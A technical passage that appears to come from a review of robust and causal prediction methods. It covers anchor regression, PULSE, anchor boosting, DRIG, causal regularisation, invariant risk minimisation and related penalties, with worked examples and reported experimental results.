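The analyst can choose γ by holding out some environments, fitting the model to the rest for each γ and comparing the prediction errors in those held out. Bühlmann suggests minimising the worst error among the held-out environments, whereas Rothenhäusler and colleagues minimise a high quantile, such as the 90th percentile. Both choices assume that future environments will differ from the training environments about as much as the training environments differ from each other. Holding out environments also requires at least three of them, because with two hospitals each fit would use only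 one, and γ makes no difference when the model is fitted to a single hospital.

The quantile method needs no held-out data but assumes that the features, target and anchor are jointly normal. At a given value of the anchor, the mean squared error is the unexplained part plus the square of the explained residual. Under normality, this square is distributed as its mean times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. The α-quantile of the error across anchor values is therefore the anchor regression objective, with γ equal to the α-quantile of that chi-squared distribution. To minimise the 95th percentile of the error, the analyst sets γ = 3.84. Pooled least squares, with γ = 1, minimises roughly the 68th percentile.

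Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested how γ affects prediction error, using 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They predicted rentals from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, and used the day as the anchor. They divided the two years into five consecutive blocks, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The 90th percentile of the daily error was lowest at a γ of about 2, where it was 10% lower than with least squares. The 5th percentile, which describes the easiest days, was lowest at a γ of about 0.35.

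The gain appears on the days that are hardest to forecast, as the theory predicts. The measured gain is slightly optimistic because the same held-out days were used to choose γ and to evaluate it. The formula for normally distributed data would have given γ = 2.7 for the 90th percentile and γ = 0.004 for the 5th, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against relying on it when the data are not normal. They also advise against making γ as large as possible, since the direction of the shifts usually changes somewhat between training and test data.

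### Instrumental variables and the meaning of the coefficients

Two-stage least squares first predicts each feature from the anchors and then regresses the target on these predictions. The predictions vary only because the anchors vary, so a hidden confounder unrelated to the anchors cannot distort the result. With one feature and two environments, the estimate is the same ratio of mean changes that gave the causal slope of Z1 earlier.

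As γ goes to infinity, anchor regression gives the causal coefficients if the anchors are valid instruments and there are enough of them. Labels for k hospitals count as k − 1 instruments, so ten features require at least eleven hospitals, and the hospitals' feature averages must differ in sufficiently distinct directions.

The disease example has only one anchor for its two features. The average residual is zero at both hospitals whenever b2 = 0, whatever the value of b1. Among these predictors, the method picks the one with the smallest error, which is the regression of severity on exposure. This regression is causal here because nothing confounds exposure and severity. If unrecorded poverty raised both, the blood value would still lose its weight in the limit, but the weight on exposure would include the effect of poverty.

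If the anchor acts on the target or on a hidden confounder, it is not a valid instrument, and the limit can be far from the causal effect. In the example of funding and nurses, when funding has variance 1, the coefficient is

(1 + 1.5γ)/(1 + γ).

This is 1 when γ = 0, 1.25 for least squares and 1.5 as γ goes to infinity. The causal effect of nurses is 1, so γ = 0 gives the correct causal answer here. Funding is a recorded confounder in this system, so the right approach is to adjust for it, as γ = 0 does. The analyst cannot tell from the data on nurses and recovery alone whether funding is a confounder or an instrument, and has to know this from elsewhere.

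The causal coefficient can even be the worse predictor at every size of shift. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which the hidden confounder shifts, and the causal coefficient does worse than partialling out, least squares and anchor regression throughout. The following system behaves in this way:

H := A + N_H
X := H + N_X
Y := X + 2H + N_Y

All noise terms have variance 1, and A is +1 or −1. When H shifts by t, the causal slope of 1 has an error of 5 + 4t², while anchor regression with γ = 5 has a slope of 2.71 and an error of about 4.02 + 0.08t². At t = 3, the errors are 41 and 4.8. The causal predictor does worse here because it uses only the effect of X on Y and ignores the information X carries about the hidden variable H. Arbitrarily strong interventions on X would break the link between X and H, and the causal predictor would then have the smaller error.

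In general, the coefficients show which features help to predict the target when the anchors' influence becomes stronger. In the limit as γ goes to infinity, the features with non-zero coefficients are what Bühlmann calls diluted causes. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that these limiting coefficients are also replicable. Given enough data, a second study gets the same coefficients if its shifts lie in the same directions and its noise has the same covariances up to a common factor. The result also requires that some b makes the explained part of the residual zero, which the analyst can test.

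The data themselves support a causal reading in one case, when the solutions for γ = 0 and unlimited γ agree. The solutions for all other values of γ then agree too, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues call the coefficients anchor stable. The first solution adjusts for the anchor and the second uses it as an instrument. These methods rest on different assumptions, so their agreement is informative. Suppose the graph has no cycles, every feature has an anchor that acts on it, the explained part can be made zero, and no effects cancel exactly. Anchor stability then implies that the coefficients are the total causal effects of the features and that no hidden variable confounds them with the target. In the disease example, the two solutions are (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 0), so the coefficients are not anchor stable.

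Rothenhäusler and colleagues applied a weak form of this idea to gene activity in 13 human tissues. For each of 200 randomly chosen target genes, they ranked the other genes by their smallest absolute anchor regression coefficient across γ between 0 and 1. The anchors were sex, the genotyping platform and several summary variables that account for known sources of variation. The top 20 genes from one tissue appeared among the top 20 in another tissue more often than with an ordinary lasso ranking.

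This is evidence about replication, not about causes. Some of the anchors were also not strictly valid, because their values came partly from the gene data. Prediction across tissues remained poor. A lasso explained 37% of the variance on new samples from the same tissue, but on other tissues it did slightly worse than predicting the average.

### K-class estimators and PULSE

Economists had been using the same formula, in K-class estimators, since the 1950s for a different purpose. A K-class estimator minimises (1 − κ) times the ordinary squared error plus κ times the part of that error explained by the instruments. Dividing by 1 − κ gives the anchor regression objective with γ = 1/(1 − κ). Least squares has κ = 0, two-stage least squares has κ = 1, and γ = 9 corresponds to κ = 8/9.

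These estimators were designed to recover a causal coefficient more accurately than two-stage least squares does in small samples. For this, κ has to approach 1 as the sample grows, because with a fixed κ below 1 the estimate never converges to the causal coefficient. However, Jakobsen and Peters (2022), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, prove that using a fixed κ below 1 minimises the worst-case prediction error over interventions on the anchors with strength up to 1/(1 − κ). The result also holds if some anchors serve as predictors, or if the analyst wrongly assumes that the anchors do not affect the target directly. It does not cover the common estimators that calculate κ from the data.

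Jakobsen and Peters also propose an estimator for causal coefficients, the p-uncorrelated least squares estimator (PULSE). It tests, for each b, whether the residual is uncorrelated with the anchors, and takes the b with the smallest prediction error among those not rejected. They show that PULSE is the K-class estimator closest to least squares that still passes the test, so it in effect uses a significance test to choose γ.

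PULSE is meant for weak instruments, which barely change the features. With such instruments, two-stage least squares divides one small, noisy difference by another, so its estimates can vary enormously. The test then rejects few values of b, so PULSE stays close to least squares, which is biased but much less variable. In simulations, PULSE had lower mean squared error than two-stage least squares and other K-class estimators in several settings, including some with weak instruments. PULSE converges to the causal coefficients as the sample grows, provided the instruments identify them. If the test rejects every b, PULSE returns a warning that the model may be wrong.

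PULSE can also succeed where a search over feature sets finds no invariant set. Suppose an instrument shifts Z1 in the confounded system, where the only feature sets are the empty set and {Z1}. Neither is invariant, because the mean of the target Z3 and the intercept of its regression on Z1 both change between environments. But the residual Z3 − Z1 keeps the same distribution, and PULSE can find the slope of 1 because it searches over coefficients instead of fitting a regression on each set.

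A significance test is a poor way to choose γ for a forecaster who expects shifts of limited size, because the result depends on the sample size. In the disease example, the largest weight on the blood value that would pass a test at the 5% level with 100 patients is about 0.17, which corresponds to γ = 4. With 10,000 patients, it would be about 0.02, or γ = 50, even though a larger study does not change how reliable the machines at future hospitals will be.

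### Anchor boosting with nonlinear learners

The objective makes sense for any function f(X) in place of X·b, but minimising it can then be difficult. Bühlmann's solution is anchor boosting, which builds f in small steps from an existing learning algorithm:

1. Start with f = 0.
2. Calculate the current residuals, and multiply the part that the anchors explain by γ.
3. Train the learning algorithm to predict these modified residuals from the features.
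4. Add a small fraction of the result, by default a tenth, to f.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a stopping rule applies.

With γ = 1, this is ordinary boosting. With a larger γ, each step gives more weight to errors that differ between environments. If the anchors are labels and some f satisfies the constraint, then as γ goes to infinity, the average residual stays constant when the anchor changes. This guarantee is weaker than in the linear model, where the whole distribution of the residual stays the same.

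Bühlmann simulated a linear system with ten features, a hidden confounder and two anchors that also acted on the target. Anchor regression with γ = 7 had clearly smaller errors than least squares when the anchors were √10 times as large in the test data as in training, but slightly larger errors when they were the same size.

Bühlmann tested anchor boosting with two learning algorithms over 100 runs, again with γ = 7, using 300 observations for training and 2,000 for testing. One algorithm was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The other fitted a linear model and then a random forest to its residuals. The target depended on two of the features, either through step functions alone or through step functions plus a linear term. The anchors had mean 0 in training. In the test data, they were centred on 1 with a wide spread (a moderate shift) or on 10 (a strong shift). The table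 shows how much he reports that anchor boosting reduced the absolute prediction error compared with the same algorithm used alone.

| Target | Shift | Learning algorithm | Median error | 80th percentile | Largest error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps | moderate | forest | 23.2% | 22.3% | 16.7% |
| Steps | moderate | linear + forest | 23.5% | 22.7% | 18.3% |
| Steps | strong | forest | 28.6% | 25.0% | 18.0% |
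| Steps | strong | linear + forest | 65.6% | 57.1% | 39.5% |
| Steps + linear | moderate | forest | 12.5% | 11.1% | −3.7% |
| Steps + linear | moderate | linear + forest | 19.5% | 18.9% | 12.6% |
| Steps + linear | strong | forest | −100.8% | −73.9% | −30.1% |
| Steps + linear | strong | linear + forest | 83.3% | 73.4% | 47.6% |

In the second-to-last row, anchor boosting had twice the median error of the random forest. Bühlmann attributes this to a forest's inability to follow a linear trend outside the training data. Each tree predicts an average of training outcomes, so its predictions level off at the edge of the training range. Under the strong shift, the features are around 20, about eight standard deviations from their training mean, and the linear term greatly raises the target.

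That explains why forests do badly here, and the structure of the simulation suggests why anchor boosting makes them worse. In training, the hidden confounder makes the target rise by more than 2 for each unit by which the features rise together. When both anchors shift equally, the target rises by only about 1 per unit. An ordinary forest has too steep a slope, which partly makes up for levelling off too early. Anchor boosting corrects the slope, so the forest's predictions end up much too low.

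The 83.3% gain in the last row also needs care because it is measured against a weak baseline. Compared with an ordinary random forest, the same anchor-boosted model reduced the median error by only 15.2%. The two figures imply that, without anchor boosting, the linear model plus forest had about five times the median error of the forest alone. Far from the training data, a linear term with the wrong slope can produce larger errors than a forest whose predictions stop rising. The duality theorem doesn't address this problem, since it assumes that the linear model holds at any distance from the training data.

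## Changes in variance, nonlinear models and shifts not seen in training

Anchor regression compares averages, so it cannot learn from a change in variance. Suppose both blood analysers in the disease example read correctly on average, but the one at the second hospital is noisier:

First hospital: X2 := Y + N_2
Second hospital: X2 := Y + N_2 + A

The offset A now varies from patient to patient, with mean 0 and variance 2. As before, the exposure X1 has variance 1 and severity is Y := X1 + N_Y. Anchor regression therefore gives the pooled least squares predictor, (2/3)X1 + (1/3)X2, for every γ, although a noisy machine is as good a reason to distrust the blood value X2 as a miscalibrated one.

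### Comparing errors instead of averages

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a method that uses both kinds of change. Distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG) compares the mean squared error between environments. Let R_e(b) be the error of the coefficients b in environment e, and let environment 0 be a reference in which the variables vary least. DRIG minimises

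R_0(b) + γ·Σₑ ωₑ(R_e(b) − R_0(b)),

where the weights ωₑ add up to 1. At γ = 0 this is least squares in the reference environment, and at γ = 1 it is pooled least squares. Larger values exaggerate the differences between environments.

In the example, the error at the second hospital exceeds the error at the first by 2·b2². With equal weights, DRIG therefore gives the blood value a coefficient of 1/(2 + γ), the same as anchor regression gave when the machines differed in calibration. If a later hospital's machine adds noise with variance 9, DRIG with γ = 9 has an error of 0.91 there, compared with 1.56 for anchor regression at every γ.

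The guarantee assumes a linear model for the features and the target,

(X, Y) := B(X, Y) + εᵉ.

Hidden variables appear here as correlations between the components of the noise εᵉ. An environment may change this noise in any way, including the target's own noise, but the matrix B must stay the same. For any b, the residual is w·εᵉ for some vector w. If S_e is the matrix of second moments of εᵉ, then R_e(b) = wᵀS_e w, and DRIG's objective is wᵀKw with

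K = S_0 + γ·Σₑ ωₑ(S_e − S_0).

This equals the largest risk over all noise vectors v with E[(u·v)²] ≤ uᵀKu for every vector u. A constant offset of 3 has the same second moment as random noise with variance 9, so the class contains both. When only the averages differ between environments, DRIG gives the same guarantee as anchor regression. With two environments, the averages can differ in only one direction, but DRIG can protect against shifts in every direction if all the noise terms vary more in the second environment.

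As γ grows without limit, the solution satisfies a condition that Shen and colleagues call gradient invariance. The gradient of the squared error in the reference environment must equal the average gradient over the environments, weighted by ωₑ. For a linear predictor, the gradient is −2 times the mean product of each feature with the residual. A feature may therefore be correlated with the residual, provided that their mean product in the reference environment equals the weighted average.

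Gradient invariance allows for hidden confounders. In the earlier example of crop yield, unrecorded soil quality made ICP reject soil moisture, the only recorded parent. Moisture has variance 3 in the first region and 6 in the second, and its covariance with yield is 4 in the first and 7 in the second. With moisture as the only feature, gradient invariance requires 4 − 3b = 7 − 6b, which gives the causal slope, b = 1. In general, DRIG recovers the causal coefficients in this limit if the environments shift all the features and do not act on the target or the hidden variables. Its robustness guarantee does not need these conditions.

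An analyst can check from the recorded features and target whether the reference environment has the smallest second moments in every direction, as the model requires. But the analyst cannot tell from the training data whether B will be the same at the next hospital, or how large γ should be.

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on gene activity in single human cells, with one of ten highly active genes as the target and the other nine as features. The training data were 11,485 cells without interventions and ten environments of 100 to 500 cells, each with an intervention on one of the ten genes. Hundreds of other environments had interventions on genes outside this group. The test used the 50 of these where a least-squares model fitted to the cells without interventions performed worst. DRIG's largest error over these 50 environments fell as γ rose and changed little once γ exceeded 5. Anchor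 regression also improved with γ but generally had a larger worst-case error, which suggests that the changes in variance contained useful information.

Choosing the environments where least squares did worst favours robust methods. In some environments, which probably resembled the untouched cells, DRIG's error rose steadily as γ increased.

In a second test, Shen and colleagues used intensive-care records to predict a patient's average heart rate between 48 and 72 hours after admission. They trained the models on 784 records from four regions of the United States and tested them on 67 from a hospital in Boston. DRIG predicted clearly better than anchor regression, which did not improve on pooled least squares. No region met the conditions for a reference environment, so the main theorem does not explain this result. The evidence is also limited because the test set was small and came from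 one hospital.

If some data from the new environment are available, an extension called DRIG-A can use them to choose γ and the weights, so that the second moments in the formula match those in the new data as closely as possible. It can work with the features alone, without labels. On the single-cell data, DRIG-A with a few labelled test cells predicted better than the methods that used only training data.

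### Two environments without a reference

In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) drop both the linear model and the reference environment. They need only two training environments with finite second moments, and start from the difference between the risks in the two, R_1(b) − R_2(b).

Suppose that the exposure has variance 4 at the first hospital and 1 at the second, while the second still has the noisier machine. Neither hospital can then serve as the reference. The difference in risk is

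3(1 − b1 − b2)² − 2·b2².

This difference is flat at the causal coefficients, (1, 0), but they do not minimise it. If b1 = 1 − b2, the difference falls without limit as b2 grows. Berarducci and colleagues therefore reverse the curvature in the directions where the difference curves downwards, so that the flat point becomes a minimum. Call this point b*, and let D(b) be the corrected difference, with D(b*) = 0. Their method, causal regularisation, minimises

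(R_1(b) + R_2(b))/2 + γ·D(b)/2.

At γ = 0 the method is least squares with equal weight on the two environments. If one environment varies less in every direction, the coefficients are the same as DRIG's with equal weights and a tuning parameter of 1 + γ. The method therefore adds most when each environment varies more than the other in some direction.

The objective again equals a worst-case risk exactly, here over all distributions whose second moments stay below a bound calculated from the two training environments. The result holds even if the environments have different causal graphs. In one illustration, a feature is an effect of the target in the first environment and a cause of it in the second.

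This generality makes the guarantee harder to interpret. The class of test distributions is a set of second moments, and without a causal model an analyst cannot work out whether a new machine or a new group of patients would fall within it. Since D(b*) = 0, b* does no worse in any environment in the class than its average in training, however large γ is. The training data cannot show that b* will do this well in the next environment.

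A causal interpretation also requires that the mean of the target given its parents is the same linear function in every environment, that the mean product of each feature with the causal residual does not change, and that the two environments differ in every direction of the feature space. When Berarducci and colleagues simulated a system with a hidden confounder and a direct intervention on the target, the estimated coefficients approached (0.44, −0.92) instead of the causal values (1, 0).

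They also used the single-cell data, with the cells without interventions as one training environment and 1,120 cells with interventions on four of the nine feature genes as the other. They tested on all 417 remaining environments instead of only the most difficult ones. Ordinary least squares had a lower error than causal regularisation in about 75% of them, mostly by a small margin, while causal regularisation was better by a larger margin in a few. When they trained on only 100 cells per environment, least squares had the lower error in 22.8% of the test environments.

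Together with the DRIG experiment, this suggests that protection against shifts helps mainly in the worst environments and can slightly reduce accuracy in ordinary ones. The result with 100 cells is harder to interpret because penalties often help in small samples by making estimates less variable, and the experiment included no other penalised method for comparison. The guarantee also covered fewer than half of the test environments. By an approximate classification, 121 lay within the class for γ = 0 and another 77 within the class for the chosen γ of 1.93.

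Berarducci and colleagues chose this γ by cross-validation, taking the value that gave the smallest D(b) on held-out data from the same two environments. This criterion measures how stable a predictor is between those two environments but not how far future environments will shift, so an analyst who expects shifts of a particular size still has to supply that knowledge.

### Nonlinear relations

DRIG's training objective is defined for any prediction function, but its robustness theorem covers only linear predictors in a linear model, as Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*. Sola and colleagues extend the guarantee to systems that become linear after a change of variables. They assume that some function φ maps the features to a vector Z = φ(X), usually with fewer entries than X, and that Z and the target follow a linear SEM in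 which environments add shifts.

In a simple case, the recorded feature is X = exp(Z) and the target is Y := 2Z + N. Y is then linear in Z but nonlinear in X.

The method first learns a version of φ and then applies DRIG to it. This version may differ from φ by an affine transformation (a reversible linear map plus a constant). For example, if it gives 3Z + 1 instead of Z, the predictor 2Z becomes (2/3)(3Z + 1) − 2/3, which is still linear. If it gave Z², the sign of Z would be lost and no linear predictor could recover it.

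To learn φ, Sola and colleagues train three neural networks together:

1. An encoder compresses the features into a few numbers.
2. A decoder takes these numbers and generates random features, which should have the same distribution as the real features that the encoder maps to those numbers.
3. A third network assigns a normal distribution to each environment, and part of the loss pushes the encoded data from that environment to follow it.

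Earlier theorems show that, under certain conditions on φ or on the distribution of Z, such an encoder recovers φ up to an affine transformation. Sola and colleagues then derive an exact formula for the worst-case risk over shifts in Z of limited strength. They believe this is the first causal guarantee for nonlinear systems that allows the strength of the shifts to be limited. They report that tests on synthetic and single-cell data support the theory and show that being able to set this limit is crucial.

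The limit applies to Z, not to the recorded features. If a typical training shift doubles X in the example above, a shift three times as large in Z multiplies X by eight. A real feature may or may not change this way, and it is hard to judge if the numbers in Z have no obvious meaning.

The analyst must choose the dimension of Z and provide a reference environment with no intervention. The analyst cannot confirm from the training data that shifts in a new environment will also be additive in Z, or that φ will stay the same there. The encoder must extrapolate correctly to feature values not seen in training.

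### Shifts in a new direction

Like anchor regression, these methods do not protect against a large shift in a direction in which no training environment shifted. In DRIG's formula, S_e − S_0 is zero in such a direction, so the class allows only as much variation there as the reference environment had, however large γ is.

More data from the same hospitals would not help, as the symptom score X3 in the disease example shows. So far it has been an effect of severity, X3 := Y + N_3, that did not shift in training. Suppose instead that it measures a symptom, such as sleeplessness, that makes the disease worse:

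X3 := X1 + M
Y := (1/2)X1 + (1/2)X3 + N′

Here M has variance 2 and N′ has variance 1/2. If all the noise is normal, the two systems produce the same distribution of exposure, symptom score and severity at both hospitals.

Now let X3 shift by d at a new hospital, and consider predictors of the form (1 − b)X1 + b·X3. Their error is

1 − 2b + 2b² + b²d² if X3 is an effect of severity, and
1 − 2b + 2b² + (1/2 − b)²d² if X3 is a cause.

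The training data determine the terms without d, but not which of the two d² terms is correct. The worst-case risk is therefore only partly identified, which is the situation Kostin, Gnecco and Yang study. In this example, the analyst chooses the b that minimises the larger of the two errors, which is b = 1/4 for any shift larger than about 1.41. The table gives the errors for a shift of 5.

| Predictor | Error if X3 is an effect | Error if X3 is a cause |
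| --- | --- | --- |
| X1 alone (b = 0) | 1 | 7.25 |
| b = 1/4 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| (X1 + X3)/2 (b = 1/2) | 6.75 | 0.50 |

Like anchor regression, DRIG approaches the last predictor as γ grows. The compromise at b = 1/4 has a much smaller worst-case error, but that error still grows with d². No value of b removes the d² term in both systems, so no predictor of this form keeps its error bounded in both systems under unlimited shifts.

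If hidden confounders are possible, many more candidate systems fit the same training data. A shift of d in X3 could change severity by θd for any number θ, and the d² term becomes (θ − b)²d². Unless the analyst can limit θ, the error has no finite bound. If θ lies in a known range, the best b for large shifts is the middle of the range, and the shift adds at most d² times the square of half the range's width. An experiment that halves the range therefore reduces this maximum to a quarter.

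### Synthetic environments from a single distribution

Yang and colleagues look for evidence about causes within a single distribution, which could help when there are no environment labels or the environments hardly differ. They assume the target's assignment is Y := g0(X) + ε, where the noise ε is independent of g0(X). The causal predictor g0 then has the same mean squared error at every predicted value, whereas other predictors may be more accurate at some values than at others.

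Suppose X3 is an effect of severity, and X1, N_Y and N_3 have uniform distributions instead of normal ones. The causal predictor X1 has an error of 1 at every predicted value. The predictor (X1 + X3)/2 has a lower average error, 1/2, but its error varies with the predicted value. Its prediction equals X1 + (N_Y + N_3)/2, which reaches its highest values only when all three variables are near their maximum. The residual (N_Y − N_3)/2 is then close to zero, as it is by symmetry at the lowest predictions, but the error is larger in between. This variation is a reason to reject X3 even though no environment has shifted it.

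To measure unevenness, Yang and colleagues create synthetic environments by reweighting the training data according to the predicted value. They show that it is enough to consider, for each threshold s, the cases with g(X) ≤ s. If the error is the same at every predicted value, the error among these cases equals the overall error for every s. For each s they calculate

E[(Y − g(X))²·1{g(X) ≤ s}] − E[(Y − g(X))²]·P(g(X) ≤ s),

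where 1{g(X) ≤ s} is 1 for the selected cases and 0 for the rest. The penalty is the square of this quantity, averaged over the distribution of predicted values. They add λ times the penalty to the ordinary prediction error. As λ grows without limit, the solution approaches the causal predictor, provided that a further orthogonality condition holds.

For a finite λ, the method protects against changes in the distribution of the features that depend on the predicted value. The relation between the features and the target stays the same in these synthetic environments, so this guarantee does not cover a new questionnaire that shifts X3. The method protects against that shift only if it gets close to the causal predictor.

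If the noise is normally distributed, we cannot tell from the data that X3 is not a cause. The residual of a least-squares fit is then independent of the prediction, so (X1 + X3)/2 also has an error with the same spread at every predicted value, and the penalty is zero. This must happen because the data could equally have come from the system in which X3 is a cause.

The assumption about ε is also strong. If severity is harder to predict at high exposures, the causal predictor has an uneven error, and the penalty pushes the solution away from that predictor. Yang and colleagues provide a test of whether the error is even, but acknowledge that a single distribution cannot show that an assignment is causal.

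When there are several environments, they calculate the penalty within each one and add it to DRIG's objective, so that the two parts protect against different kinds of shift. On the single-cell data, following Shen and colleagues' experimental setup, this combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings.

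## Learning invariant representations instead of selecting features

The methods described so far choose or weight features that could plausibly be causes, such as an exposure or the activity of a gene. The pixels of an image are not such features. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a neural network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the training photographs show cows on green pasture and camels in the desert, so the network can do well by relying on the background, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Removing some pixels would not help, because the same pixel can show part of a cow in one photograph and grass in the next. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that causal relations hold between the objects photographed, not between pixels. Words in a text pose the same problem because their meaning depends on context.

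The alternative is to learn a representation, a function Φ that turns the raw input into new variables whose relation to the target is the same in every environment. In the cow example, Φ should keep the animal's shape and discard the background.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for a representation Φ and a predictor w on top of it such that no environment would prefer a different w. The problem is

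min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w also minimises Rₑ(v∘Φ) over all v, for every e.

Rₑ is the expected loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ first and then w. With squared error, the best w in an environment is the mean of Y given Φ(X), so IRM requires this mean to be the same function of Φ(X) in every environment. IRM lets the noise in Y vary between environments, but ICP does not. In one of their examples, X1 and the noise in Y both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and X2 is Y plus noise of variance 1. Regression on both features gives X2 a weight of 10/11 in the first environment and 20/21 in the second, whereas regression on X1 alone has slope 1 in both.

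This problem has two levels, because checking the condition on w means solving another minimisation in every environment. The practical version avoids this by treating Φ(X) as the prediction itself and asking whether multiplying it by a constant w would reduce the loss in any environment. If w = 1 is already best, the derivative of the loss with respect to w is zero there. The method therefore minimises

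Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ·(dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

At λ = 0 this is ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the loss on the pooled data. With squared error, the derivative is −2 times the mean product of the prediction and its residual. EILLS penalises a similar product for each selected feature, but IRM has only one per environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this version on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but they flipped it at random in 25% of cases, so no model can predict it from shape with more than 75% accuracy. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matches the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

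| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape | 75% | 75% |

IRM performs almost as well as a network that never sees the colours. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings using accuracy in the test environment, which a forecaster facing a new environment could not do. With randomly drawn settings, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training. But the network with the best results on the training environments would have done worse in the test environment than always predicting zero.

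### Penalising differences in loss or between images of one object

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) compares the losses in the training environments directly. Its main method, V-REx, minimises the sum of these losses plus β times their variance. If a model has a loss of 0.5 in one environment and 0.7 in another, a further shift of the same kind could raise it to 0.9, whereas equal losses suggest that the shift does not affect the model's performance. DRIG later used the same idea with a reference environment. In a linear SEM, Krueger and colleagues prove that equal losses under three different do-interventions on each feature are enough to identify the causal coefficients. V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy on the coloured digits, using the settings chosen for IRM, and did better than IRM when the mix of digits or colours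 also differed between environments. But if the target is noisier in one environment than in another, the causal predictor has unequal losses and V-REx penalises it. In simulations of this kind, V-REx performed poorly and IRM succeeded.

*Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017) proposes a method that does not need environment labels. It assumes that an object causes its image through core features and style features, and that outside interventions can change only the style features, such as brightness or posture. Some images must carry an identifier, for example to show that two photographs are of the same person. The method penalises the variance of the prediction among images with the same label and identifier, since only style can differ between them. In one example, the training photographs of people with glasses are of lower quality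 than those of people without. An ordinary network had an error rate of 2% on photographs with the same difference in quality, but 65% after Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen reversed the difference. They report that the penalty considerably improves accuracy under changes in quality, brightness and colour. They also prove that a sufficiently strong penalty protects against strong interventions on style in large samples. However, if no person appears under two kinds of lighting, the penalty does not discourage the network from using lighting to make its predictions.

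### How many environments IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, a linear representation that is invariant across enough sufficiently different training environments is invariant across all environments. The recorded features may be a scrambled mixture of stable and unstable variables, as long as a linear map can recover the stable ones. With d features and a representation of rank r, the guarantee requires more than d − r + d/r training environments, so 100 features and a rank of 10 require more than 100. Arjovsky and colleagues call this requirement pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

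In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) derive a sharper condition for classification. In their model, the label has a fixed relation to some hidden variables, but its relation to d_e others, called environmental features, changes across environments. If the observed data are a linear function of these variables, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when the number of environments exceeds d_e. With d_e or fewer environments, the solution relies on environmental features.

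A small example shows why. Let y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and suppose a photograph has two environmental features, background greenness and brightness. Their means are 2y and y in one country and y and 2y in another, with independent noise of variance 1 in each feature. Each feature's relation to the label differs between the countries, but the sum of the features has mean 3y and variance 2 in both. The best classifier based on the sum is therefore the same in both countries, so IRM can use the sum along with the animal's shape, which lowers the training error. In a country where both means are −y, the sum points to the wrong animal. A third training environment with means 2y and 2y would have shown that the sum is not invariant, because its mean there is 4y.

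A real photograph has many more than two environmental features, and data sets seldom contain that many environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that with too few environments, a predictor that uses *only* environmental features can satisfy IRM's condition and have a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

Their result for nonlinear models is worse for IRM. They construct a predictor that relies only on the invariant features when the data are near the training environments, and behaves like an ordinarily trained model everywhere else. In high dimensions, nearly all the training data lie in the region near the training environments. With 1,000 environmental features, fewer than one training image in 30 trillion can fall outside it, so the penalty is almost zero and no realistic sample would distinguish this predictor from one that uses only invariant features everywhere.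 But an environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means lies almost entirely outside the region. If the correlations are also reversed there, more than 97% of the predictions can be wrong.

This proves that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training a network would find it. Still, IRM's objective hardly favours the truly invariant predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to similar methods, including the penalty on the variance of the losses. IRM would avoid this failure if the training environments covered the whole range of possible environments, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that ordinary training would then do equally well.

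### When the practical penalty accepts the wrong predictor

Kamath and colleagues show that the practical version of IRM can fail even with unlimited data and only two binary features. Their example is a simplified version of the coloured digits. The label Y is +1 or −1. The shape X1 differs from Y in 10% of cases in every environment. The colour X2 differs from Y in 20% of cases in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The table gives half the mean squared error, with the practical version at its limit for large λ.

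| How often colour differs from label | Ordinary training | IRM, exact | IRM, practical | Always predicting 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 25% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 90% (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Exact IRM predicts 0.8·X1 and ignores the colour. The practical version predicts about ±0.96 when shape and colour agree and ±0.29 when they disagree, so it relies on colour more than ordinary training does. Its penalty depends only on the mean product of prediction and residual. In this system, that mean is a linear function of how often the colour differs from the label, so if it is zero at two rates, it is zero at every rate. Adding environments of the same kind therefore does not rule this predictor out, and the practical version selects it over 0.8·X1 as long as its average training loss is lower. With actual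 coloured digits and these rates, IRM and ordinary training performed about equally badly.

In the disease example with two hospitals, pooled least squares predicts severity as (2/3)X1 + (1/3)X2, where X2 is the blood value. These predictions are on average 1/3 too high at the hospital whose analyser reads 1 too high, and 1/3 too low at the other. The relation between prediction and severity therefore differs between the hospitals. But at each hospital the covariance of prediction and residual is 1/9 and the product of their averages is −1/9, so the mean product of prediction and residual is zero. Among linear predictors, the practical version of IRM therefore returns pooled least squares for every λ. V-REx does the same, because the error is 2/3 at both hospitals. Anchor regression detects the difference between the hospitals because it compares average residuals.

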